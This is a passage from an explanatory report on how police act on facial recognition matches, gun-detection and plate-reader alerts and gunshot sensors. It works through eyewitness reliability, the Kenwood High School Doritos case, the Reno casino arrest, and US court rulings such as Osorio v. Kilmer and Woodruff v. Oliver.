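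A second witness strengthens the evidence considerably if the two make mistakes independently. At the experiment's rates for the largest gallery, both would pick a guilty suspect about 30 percent of the time and an innocent look-alike about 4 percent of the time. If both picked the suspect, a 10 percent probability of guilt would rise to about 45 percent.

But the two witnesses' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same look-alike beside the same fillers. Suppose that one look-alike in five resembles the culprit so closely that 60 percent of witnesses pick him, while only 10 percent pick each of the others. On average, 20 percent of witnesses would still pick the look-alike, but both witnesses would pick an innocent man 8 percent of the time instead of 4. If both still picked a guilty man 30 percent of the time, their agreement would raise the same initial suspicion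 only to about 30 percent. These proportions are invented, since nobody has measured how much look-alikes vary in this respect.

Fitzgerald describes an older case in which even more witnesses agreed. A victim saw Thomas Haynesworth, who was innocent, on the street and accused him, and four more victims then picked him out in police lineups. No software was involved, but he became a suspect because of how he looked, so the lineups had the same weakness as those that follow a face search.

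### What should police have before they hold a lineup?

Guidelines written for the American Psychological Association's psychology and law division, which Argueta and colleagues quote, recommend that police have "evidence-based grounds" to suspect a person of the specific crime before putting him in a lineup. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, asks for a "substantial basis" to believe that he committed it, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff's lawsuit. The first column of the table shows the reason for such a rule. A witness of the same ability produces a far more reliable result when half of the suspects are guilty than when one in 50 is.

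A face match can sometimes provide that much suspicion. It is better than a hunch, and with a clear picture, recent software and a strict threshold, the top candidate may well be the person in the picture. If the picture shows that person committing the crime, then on a literal reading the match could count as evidence-based grounds. But detectives seldom know how likely a given match is to be right, and with a poor probe image the chance may be closer to 2 percent than to 50.

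Even when a face match is strong, a lineup is bad at revealing that the match has picked out an innocent lookalike. The recommendation is mainly about how much suspicion police need before a lineup, but when the suspicion comes from a face match, its source also matters. If a fingerprint and a face match each made a suspect 50 percent likely to be guilty, the lineup would still be a much better test of the fingerprint. A face match alone should therefore not be enough to justify a lineup.

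Some official bodies have moved towards this view. Fitzgerald reports that a draft guide from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes standards for face comparison, advises against relying on an eyewitness identification alone to corroborate a lead. Indiana's law and Detroit's police rules now require other evidence before a lineup. After Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief had already conceded that going straight from a match to a lineup could "taint" the lineup.

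The main objection to this rule is that some crimes leave police with only a video and a victim. After a street robbery by a stranger, a detective with a match and no other evidence could not show the victim the suspect's picture, and some robbers would probably escape as a result. But when the match is weak, a lineup would leave police far short of proof anyway. The detective can also keep investigating, because the match provides a name, which is enough to start looking for other evidence.

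### What would count as independent evidence

To judge whether a piece of evidence is independent, a detective can ask whether an innocent man would be more likely to produce it just because he looks like the culprit. Witnesses are more likely to pick such a man from a lineup. But he is no more likely than anyone else to have left a fingerprint on the till or to have the stolen watch at home. Several kinds of evidence pass this test, though each can mislead in other ways:

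| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location records, such as phone or GPS data | Whether the person's phone or car was near the scene at the time | Somebody else may have had it, or the person may live nearby |
| Work records | That the person was somewhere else | A colleague may have clocked in for them |
| Plate-reader check | Whether the person's car was in the area | The camera may misread the plate, miss the car or record another driver |
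| Physical traces, such as fingerprints or DNA | That the person touched something at the scene | The trace may come from an innocent visit |
| Recovered property | That the person has the stolen goods | They may have bought them from the thief |

The ACLU says detectives in Williams's case collected no fingerprints or DNA from the shop. It also alleges that a proper investigation would have shown that he was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft.

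Evidence can be independent of the match and still be weak. The Innocence Project (2026), a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, describes such a case in a court brief about plate readers. In 2025 a police officer in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel. A plate reader had correctly recorded her vehicle nearby, and a doorbell video showed someone who generally resembled her, but she had been on her way to a tailor. The officer refused to look at dashboard video that could have cleared her. Police dropped the charge only after she spent days collecting evidence, including GPS records, and wrote to them.

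Her presence in the area added little to the resemblance because many innocent people drive through it. A plate reading in Jacksonville Beach would have been much stronger evidence against Dillon because he lived so far away. As with a lineup, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent.

Detectives also have to count the checks that don't support the match. If a detective checks phone data, plate readers, bank records and work records but reports only the one that fits, the evidence will look stronger than it is. Dillon's warrant application left out a plate-reader search that didn't support the match.

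A witness can still provide independent evidence about things other than the face. If the witness remembers a tattoo on the robber's forearm, a limp, a first name or the car he left in, a detective can check those details against the person the search returned, as long as the witness described them before seeing that person's picture. There is no particular reason to expect a look-alike to have the same tattoo. An identification from a witness who already knew the culprit and named him without prompting would be stronger still.

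## What happens when an alert sends officers at once?

Officers who respond to a real-time alert from a camera or microphone may have only minutes to check whether it is correct, and they may know only what a dispatcher tells them over the radio. If the dispatcher mentions a gun, they may arrive with their own guns drawn and handcuff the person before asking any questions.

An alert also passes quickly from one person to the next, and a correction has to reach everyone who might still act on it. At a Maryland high school in 2025, police still arrived 17 minutes after safety staff had cancelled a false alert.

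### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with three friends, waiting for a lift home from football practice. Their coach had given them Doritos. The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to look for firearms in security camera video, and it flagged an object in Allen's hand. According to the lawsuit the four boys filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent.

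A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that Omnilert's monitoring staff then verified the image and passed it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The dispatch time comes from the boys' complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

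| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

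According to the complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, several of the officers with guns drawn. They ordered Allen and his friends to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said. Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". Officers who believed there was a gun could easily have mistaken a frightened boy running away for an armed one escaping.

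### Where the cancellation was lost

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Only the central safety staff were supposed to act on it. The others, including the principal, Kate Smith, received it only for their information.

Smith opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, which came in another text. Smith told investigators that she had tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The boys' lawyer says she decided to override the cancellation.

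The school resource officer then passed the report to the precinct because it was after school hours. By then it was a report of a person with a weapon, and apparently nobody mentioned that three officials, including a police sergeant, had already rejected the alert. The ten police recipients should have received the cancellation too, but it did not reach the officers on their way to the school. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

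WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that, according to the boys' lawyers, the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. It is hard to know whether another check would have revealed the mistake. Omnilert's spokesman said the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

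### How the school system and the vendor responded

Omnilert at first expressed regret but said the process had "functioned as intended", according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The superintendent at the time said much the same, as quoted in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. This is true if the process ends when the safety staff cancel the alert, but the boys were on their knees because of what happened afterwards.

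After the lawsuit, the company changed its tone and apologised to the boys. It said the episode "should not have happened" and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The school system still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). It has retrained administrators and police, and said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which include reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The inspector general could not confirm that the original training had taken place, because nobody produced attendance records.

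Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. That arrangement would have prevented the Kenwood stop without any improvement to the software, because the safety staff had made the right decision, which other recipients of the alert then undid.

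The inspector general found no racial bias in Omnilert, software that analyses objects and takes no account of race. All four boys are Black, and Allen's grandfather doubts that the principal would have reported white students. A finding about the software can't show whether he is right, or whether officers would have approached white students in the same way.

The boys are seeking damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures to verify alerts and communicate cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

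### How many gun alerts involve a gun?

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares this with the inspector general's more complicated figures. Omnilert's monitoring staff dismissed 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, staff forwarded about 400, and fewer than four of those required a call to the police.

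An alert that does not need police isn't necessarily a software error, because some of the objects were replica guns or deserved a closer look. But the figures give a dispatcher a good idea of what to expect from an alert that nobody at the school has checked. Like a "93 percent" face match, the 90 percent score is a poor guide because it does not account for the base rate, which here is how rarely students carry guns.

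Other schools have also had false alarms. Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a detection system mistook a student's clarinet for a firearm, TechSpot reported. In November 2026 a Pennsylvania high school switched off a different kind of detector, which the school had been helping to train, because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

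Gun detection software can also miss guns. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville. A student injured in the attack is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and did not identify the handgun before the shooting. The student also alleges that the company failed to disclose adequately how much detection depends on lighting, distance and camera position. If Omnilert made its software more sensitive to catch more guns, the software would probably also flag more harmless objects, such as bags of crisps.

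### A casino alert in Reno

Haste partly explains what happened at Kenwood, but very little about Jason Killinger's arrest. In September 2023 he was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, when its facial recognition system matched him with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security guards stopped him and called the police.

Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard, with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The officer, Richard Jager, rang his supervisor about the discrepancy. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the supervisor told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish who he was. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

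Nobody was in danger and Jager had time to make a phone call, so he should have checked the match before the arrest instead of using the arrest to check it. He also suspected an accomplice, which led him to treat a genuine licence, the best evidence against the match, as a sign of another crime. An innocent person is unlikely to be carrying anything that would persuade an officer who reasons this way.

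Body-camera footage of the man who had received the trespass notice was better evidence. Detective Monique Sheahan later watched it and saw that he wasn't Killinger. She found no evidence of a conspiracy. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that, according to court records, she concluded the arrest was wrongful but was under orders not to write a report saying so.

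In January 2026 Jager took full responsibility in sworn testimony. He said that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there had been none. He had also testified that his department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he may have made hundreds of such arrests.

The evidence about the casino's system conflicts. Its security director testified that the false positive rate was around 10 percent, but a former security officer said in a sworn declaration that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false. He described up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 percent, some of them for people who looked nothing alike. The two may have been counting different things, such as alerts before and after a guard looked at the pictures, and neither figure seems to come from a controlled test. Even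 if only 10 percent of alerts were wrong, about ten of every 100 people police arrested on an alert alone would be the wrong person.

The casino has settled with Killinger. In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed him to add the city of Reno to his lawsuit over its lack of training, and his lawyers have since asked her to find the city liable without a trial. They have also hired a policing expert who argues that the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man.

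### Live alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police runs live facial recognition on a much larger scale, and its published error figures are much better than the casino's by either account. In the year to September 2025, by the force's own count, its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false, and officers made 962 arrests. Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, partly because watchlists include people whom police only want to check, such as those under court-imposed conditions.

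Eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black, though Black people make up only about one in seven Londoners. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the crowds at the chosen sites may differ from London as a whole. The count may also miss some errors, because officers who lose someone in the crowd after an alert may never learn whether the match was right.

A low rate of false alerts is also weak evidence of how officers treat the people affected. In February 2024, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother. The officers who stopped him doubted the match but still threatened to arrest him if he would not give fingerprints.

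Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, lost a High Court case against the force on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the case as a challenge to the force's policy on live facial recognition. That policy dates from September 2024, seven months after the stop, so the ruling does not establish that the officers handled Thompson properly. The judges rejected the argument that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, when and against whom to use the cameras, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. They also found that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026),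 in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. An appeal was planned, according to Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

People who have thought about these risks may still accept the cameras under strict conditions. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police officers, 11 community representatives and four academics, many of whom already worked on racial disparities in policing. All three discussion groups that returned a rating for live facial recognition called it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend called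 it unacceptable.

### Number plates

Alerts from license plate readers have led police to point guns at children, even though plates are easier to match than faces. Two cars in one state should not have the same plate.

On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam's car after a plate reader flagged it as stolen. She was taking her six-year-old daughter, her sister and two nieces to a nail salon. Officers drew their guns, made the family lie face down in a car park and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. In 2024 the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

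The camera had read the characters correctly, so more accurate software would not have helped. The officers needed the state and the type of vehicle, which were both in the record of the stolen vehicle. They could have told a car from a motorcycle without a long investigation.

In other cases the camera misreads the plate. In Española, New Mexico, in 2023, police held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a camera misread one digit of a plate. In a trial in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, about 37 percent of plate-reader hits were misreads. Newer cameras may be more accurate, and an officer behind the car can usually check the plate before turning on the patrol car's lights.

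Even a correct and current reading may lead police to the wrong person. In 2025, an officer wrongly accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel in an area she had indeed driven through.

### Gunshot sensors

Officers have less information when the alert is a sound. The company behind ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system in the United States, has staff listen to each recording before alerting the police. Two city audits examined what officers found when they arrived.

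Chicago's inspector general reviewed 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or about 9 percent. New York City's comptroller found that police there responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 as shootings, or about 13 percent. They judged 47 unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

These figures are not error rates, because real gunfire can leave no evidence. People can fire a gun, hit nothing and take the cartridge cases with them, and a revolver does not eject any. The company argues that many unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, and some surely were. But for an officer on the way to the scene, whether anyone there has a gun matters more than whether the sound was a gunshot, and the audits suggest that the officer will usually find no evidence of a crime.

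People who happen to be nearby bear the risk. In January 2024, Chicago officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert heard a bang, and one of them fired at, but missed, a boy who was setting off fireworks. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. Those officers were treating earlier alerts as a reason to suspect people who had no connection to those alerts.

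### A face scan on an immigration officer's phone

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. Thompson said the officials had also told the committee that an officer could disregard evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate.

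If that account is right, the agency had adopted Jager's mistake in Reno as policy. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that officers had scanned a woman in Oregon twice and the app had returned two different names, so at least one was wrong.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended the app as lawful and said that it uses a high matching threshold and searches a limited set of immigration records. A high threshold makes false matches rarer, but it doesn't justify an officer trusting a face match over a birth certificate when the two conflict. Searching only immigration records is also a weakness when the person is a citizen, who may not be in them.

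### What can officers check in the time available?

Most of these mistakes were possible to catch within minutes, with information that somebody already had:

| Alert | Quick checks | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on camera | Watch the video again; ask someone at the site; ask whether anyone has cancelled the alert | Whether a realistic object is a real gun |
| Face on a live camera | Compare the pictures; ask for a name and identity documents; read why the person is on the watchlist | Whether the person has false documents |
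| Number plate | Read the plate by eye; compare the state, make and colour; confirm that the vehicle is still listed as stolen | Who is driving, and whether they know |
| Gunfire | Replay the recording; look for emergency calls or video from the same place | Who fired, and whether they are still there |

The argument against waiting is strongest for guns, because a delay of a minute or two during a shooting can lead to more deaths. Omnilert says that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". JT Wilkins, an executive at its competitor ZeroEyes, says that early detection gets information to first responders faster, ideally before anyone fires. According to KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, ZeroEyes had sent about 4,000 alerts during 2026, and more than 160 of them led police to apprehend someone. In *Can AI Technology Really Stop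 School Violence Before It Happens?*, Carder (2026) mentions a school district whose system identified six real firearms.

Those figures are evidence that the systems find some guns, but they don't measure how many shootings the alerts prevented. By ZeroEyes' own numbers, about 96 percent of its alerts did not lead to an apprehension. A school might reasonably accept many false alarms to stop one shooting if the false alarms did little harm, but at Kenwood, officers responding to one pointed guns at four teenagers.

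Police can reduce that harm without delaying their departure. The safety staff at Kenwood needed up to two minutes to reject the alert, and the first officer arrived two minutes after dispatch. If police had set out at 7:04, they would have reached the school at about the time the staff finished checking. Officers can therefore drive while someone else looks at the video, as long as that person can reach them by radio and they know before they get out of the car that the alert is unconfirmed or cancelled. If the check is unfinished when they arrive, they may have to approach someone who could be armed, but they can look at the picture first and keep their distance if nobody is shooting.

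The same argument is much weaker for drawing guns over a stolen vehicle when officers can follow the car for another minute and read its plate. It offers no support for arresting a man with a valid driving licence because he was mistaken for someone who once fell asleep in a casino.

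## What have courts said about acting on a match?

Courts in the United States judge an arrest by what the police knew when they made it. Police can have good grounds to suspect the wrong person, so an innocent person can lose a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. Few rulings deal with facial recognition directly, because several people who sued after a false match have settled and others are still waiting for a trial. Two federal judges, one in Kentucky and one in Michigan, have reached opposite results in cases that look alike at first.

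### How a wrongful-arrest claim works

People usually sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets them seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. They must show that the officer lacked probable cause. That is a fairly low standard, requiring more than mere suspicion but less evidence than a prosecutor would need to take the case to a jury.

A warrant makes the claim much harder to win. If a judge approved the arrest and the warrant looks valid, the officer normally has a complete defence, because the judge has already decided that the evidence was sufficient. A court that reviews the warrant later considers only what was in the application, not evidence that the police could have found but never looked for.

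The main way to challenge a warrant is to prove that the officer misled the judge by making a false statement or leaving something out, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false statements from the application, adds the missing facts and asks whether it still shows probable cause. If it does, the challenge fails. Carelessness is not enough, so a detective who simply forgets to mention a suspect's scar has not broken this rule, even if the scar would have cleared the suspect.

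Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The person suing usually has to find an earlier ruling with similar facts. When the technology is new, the first person to sue over a particular misuse may lose because no such ruling exists. Courts make an exception for conduct so obviously unlawful that any reasonable officer would have known it was unlawful without a precedent.

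Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation. Jason Killinger, whom police arrested at the Reno casino, is trying to prove that the city is liable on these grounds. Wilkins reports in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest* that his suit alleges hundreds of city employees made thousands of arrests in the same way.

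### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence in the name of Ernesto Ramirez. The teller thought the licence was fake and refused, and the man left. A security camera had a clear view of his face. Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal news site, reports Alain Vizcay Osorio's allegations about what happened next.

Some weeks later, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through a facial recognition system. It returned a custody photograph of Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer decided that the profile also belonged to Osorio, for reasons that remain unclear. Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black and had facial hair, but they had different haircuts, head shapes, features and skin tones.

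Kilmer then swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the custody photograph using "investigative tools", had compared it with the video, and that the two men matched. The rest of the complaint described the crime but did not describe the person who committed it. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 based on the complaint. (ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, the year the man went to the bank.) They took him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lived, when the man presented the cheque.

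Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and for malicious prosecution, which in this court means causing somebody's continued detention without probable cause. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case in his favour on the written claims alone, before either side had gathered evidence. Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. In a passage quoted by ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

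The way Kilmer had obtained the warrant kept it from protecting him. Only the "investigative tools" and the claimed resemblance connected Osorio with the bank. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio. The police department's own policy also counted against Kilmer, because it had warned him that facial recognition is only a guide and cannot establish probable cause without further investigation.

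Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. *Snyder* held that an officer does not make a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith concluded that the ruling did not help Kilmer, because nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge and the unchecked information came from an FBI file. He wrote that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate the output of AI.

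The distinction between an FBI file and a face match is reasonable if the file records something a person has already established, since a face match only suggests who somebody might be. But that depends on what the file contains, not on which agency it came from. The FBI also runs facial recognition searches for other agencies, and an unchecked candidate from one of those searches would be no better than the candidate Kilmer had.

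On qualified immunity, Kilmer argued that no court had held it unconstitutional to rely only on facial recognition for probable cause. Meredith replied that Osorio did not need a case about facial recognition, because earlier Sixth Circuit rulings had established that officers may not base probable cause on unreliable evidence or obtain an arrest with recklessly false statements. He added that the conduct was obviously unlawful even without those rulings.

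To explain why, Meredith imagined a detective who investigates a bank robbery with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The detective asks it about each person he passes on the street until it answers yes. He then applies for a warrant to arrest that person and writes that he used "investigative tools". Any reasonable officer would know that this was not enough. Meredith accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting it without question was not very different in principle.

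The Magic 8 Ball comparison describes the detective better than the software, to which it is unfair. A match from a clear picture can be good evidence, while a Magic 8 Ball's answer has nothing to do with the passer-by. But a detective who checks nothing, and then describes the source too vaguely for the judge to check it, would have acted the same way whether the tool was good or useless.

This was a ruling on the pleadings, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer said in the complaint that he had compared the pictures himself, and he could still get immunity later if evidence shows that he did more than Osorio believes. Meredith also allowed Osorio to amend the lawsuit to allege that Kilmer's falsehoods and omissions were deliberate or reckless. Without that allegation, the warrant would have been a much stronger defence.

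### Woodruff v. Oliver

Porcha Woodruff's claim failed, although she, like Osorio, was innocent. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a man told Detroit police on 29 January 2023 that a robber had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent much of that day with a woman he did not know. After he dropped her off, she got into another vehicle, and the robber got out of it. He thought she might have drugged him.

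The next day a woman handed in his stolen phone at a petrol station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver watched the station's video, thought the woman fitted the description he had given, and requested a facial recognition search. The still from the video was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice.

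Another detective put Woodruff in a photo lineup, using a custody photograph taken eight years earlier, not the one the search had returned. The victim picked her, saying he had spent several hours with the woman. Police also had a lead to someone else. The man they caught driving the stolen car said the woman in the video was called Trinidad, the name the victim had given, and that he was friends with her on Facebook.

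A prosecutor and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant, and officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. As soon as Oliver saw Woodruff, she realised that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Oliver testified that her superior told her to question Woodruff anyway and that she could not disregard a valid warrant. Oliver also told the magistrate that police had the wrong woman. Woodruff spent about ten hours in jail, according to a report by Ed White of the Associated Press, and then went to hospital with contractions. The charges ended on 7 March.

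Judge Judith Levy ruled against Woodruff on 5 August 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Oliver had argued that she could not be liable because other officers made the arrest. Levy rejected this, since Oliver had led the investigation and written the warrant application. But she found that Woodruff's arguments did not overcome the protection the warrant gave Oliver.

Her lawyer argued that a 15-minute drive to Woodruff's home would have shown that she was pregnant. Levy replied that this was not a challenge to the application itself, and that he had cited no law requiring Oliver to investigate further when she knew of nothing that pointed to Woodruff's innocence. He also identified three omissions from the application:

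| Omission | Why it did not help Woodruff |
|---|---|
| The lineup photograph was eight years old | No sign that Oliver knew its age, or that it would have changed the decision |
| Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver saw none on the woman in the video | The tattoo might have been too small to see, faded or out of view; leaving it out may have been negligent, but not reckless |
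| Woodruff was eight months pregnant | No sign that Oliver knew this before the arrest |

The law requires little of officers here. Woodruff's pregnancy was the most obvious evidence of her innocence, but it could not help her because nobody had looked for it. Officers have less to disclose when they know less, so a thin investigation can be safer for an officer than a thorough one that turns up facts that weaken the case.

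Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but said Woodruff's arguments were "not viable under current law". She did not decide whether the facial recognition search had undermined probable cause. The ACLU had argued in a brief that it had, and Levy found its points about the technology compelling. But Woodruff's lawyer told the court he was not adopting the argument, and a judge usually cannot decide a case on an argument that neither side makes. Levy said in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had found a precedent that would have warned her.

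### Why did one claim survive and the other fail?

The victim's choice of Woodruff is the most visible difference between the cases, but there were several others.

| | Osorio | Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before evidence; the judge assumed the allegations were true | After evidence |
| Evidence besides the match | The detective's own comparison | The victim's choice from a lineup |
| What the officer allegedly hid | That the name came from facial recognition, with nothing to back it up | The age of a photograph, a tattoo and a pregnancy |
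| Argument that the match was too weak | Central to the claim | Disclaimed by her lawyer |
| Qualified immunity | Refused for now | Likely, according to a footnote |

In Woodruff's case, Levy left open whether a match plus a lineup is enough for an arrest. But a detective who wants to avoid Kilmer's position can easily show a witness six photographs before applying for the warrant. A lineup built on a face match is weak corroboration, but it may well satisfy the judge.

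The judges disagree more directly about immunity. Both must follow Sixth Circuit precedent, but neither is bound by the other's rulings. Levy thought that an officer in 2023 had no fair warning about relying on facial recognition. Meredith thought that general principles gave Kilmer enough warning. The case against Kilmer was also stronger, since he allegedly had no witness and disregarded his own department's policy.

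The Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that Woodruff's lawyer confirmed an appeal was under way. The appeal may not settle much about facial recognition, because appeals courts seldom consider arguments that a party gave up at trial. Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida could be a better test. He was also picked from a lineup, but the ACLU alleges that the detective deliberately left evidence of his innocence out of the warrant application.

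### When the application hides the search

The exception for misleading applications helps only people who find out what the judge was not told. Kilmer's "investigative tools" at least suggested some kind of software, but the application in the case of Randal Quran Reid, whom police arrested over thefts in Louisiana, did not. A detective in Jefferson Parish had identified him with Clearview AI but attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the same identification to get another warrant.

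The Jefferson Parish sheriff's office also obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft and later withdrew them. The same judge signed all the warrants on the word of "a credible source". A judge who knew that one program had suggested several people might have asked how reliable it was. The sheriff's office settled with Reid for $200,000, so no court decided whether the phrase "a credible source" was unlawfully misleading.

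In a criminal case, the defendant can instead ask the court to suppress evidence that police got by misleading a judge, so that prosecutors cannot use it at trial. This happened in *State v. Tolbert*, in Cleveland, Ohio. On 14 February 2024 a robber shot Blake Story, who walked home and died in his apartment. A camera recorded the attack, but the footage was too unclear to identify anyone, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

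Police then found video from a nearby shop of a man who matched the suspect's description. They sent it to a state intelligence group, which searched for his face with Clearview AI and got the name Qeyeon Tolbert. Even a correct match could show only that Tolbert was the man in the shop, and the link between that man and the killing depended on the description. Police used the result to get a warrant for Tolbert's home without telling the judge about facial recognition. They found a gun there that they said was the murder weapon.

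In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed the evidence from the search. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* emphasises that the police had also failed to disclose the facial recognition search.

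Both problems matter because a weak warrant does not always lead to suppression. American courts generally admit the evidence if officers relied in good faith on a judge's approval, but not if the officer misled the judge. The defence lawyers' association NACDL therefore argues, in a brief supporting Tolbert, that the detective's statements were intentionally or recklessly false. If the detective had disclosed the search and a judge had still approved the warrant, Tolbert would have found it harder to get the evidence suppressed.

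Prosecutors appealed to Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals. The ACLU of Ohio's page on the case, last updated on 11 December 2025, still listed it as active. McMonagle's decision does not bind other judges, but an appeal ruling could guide courts across the district.

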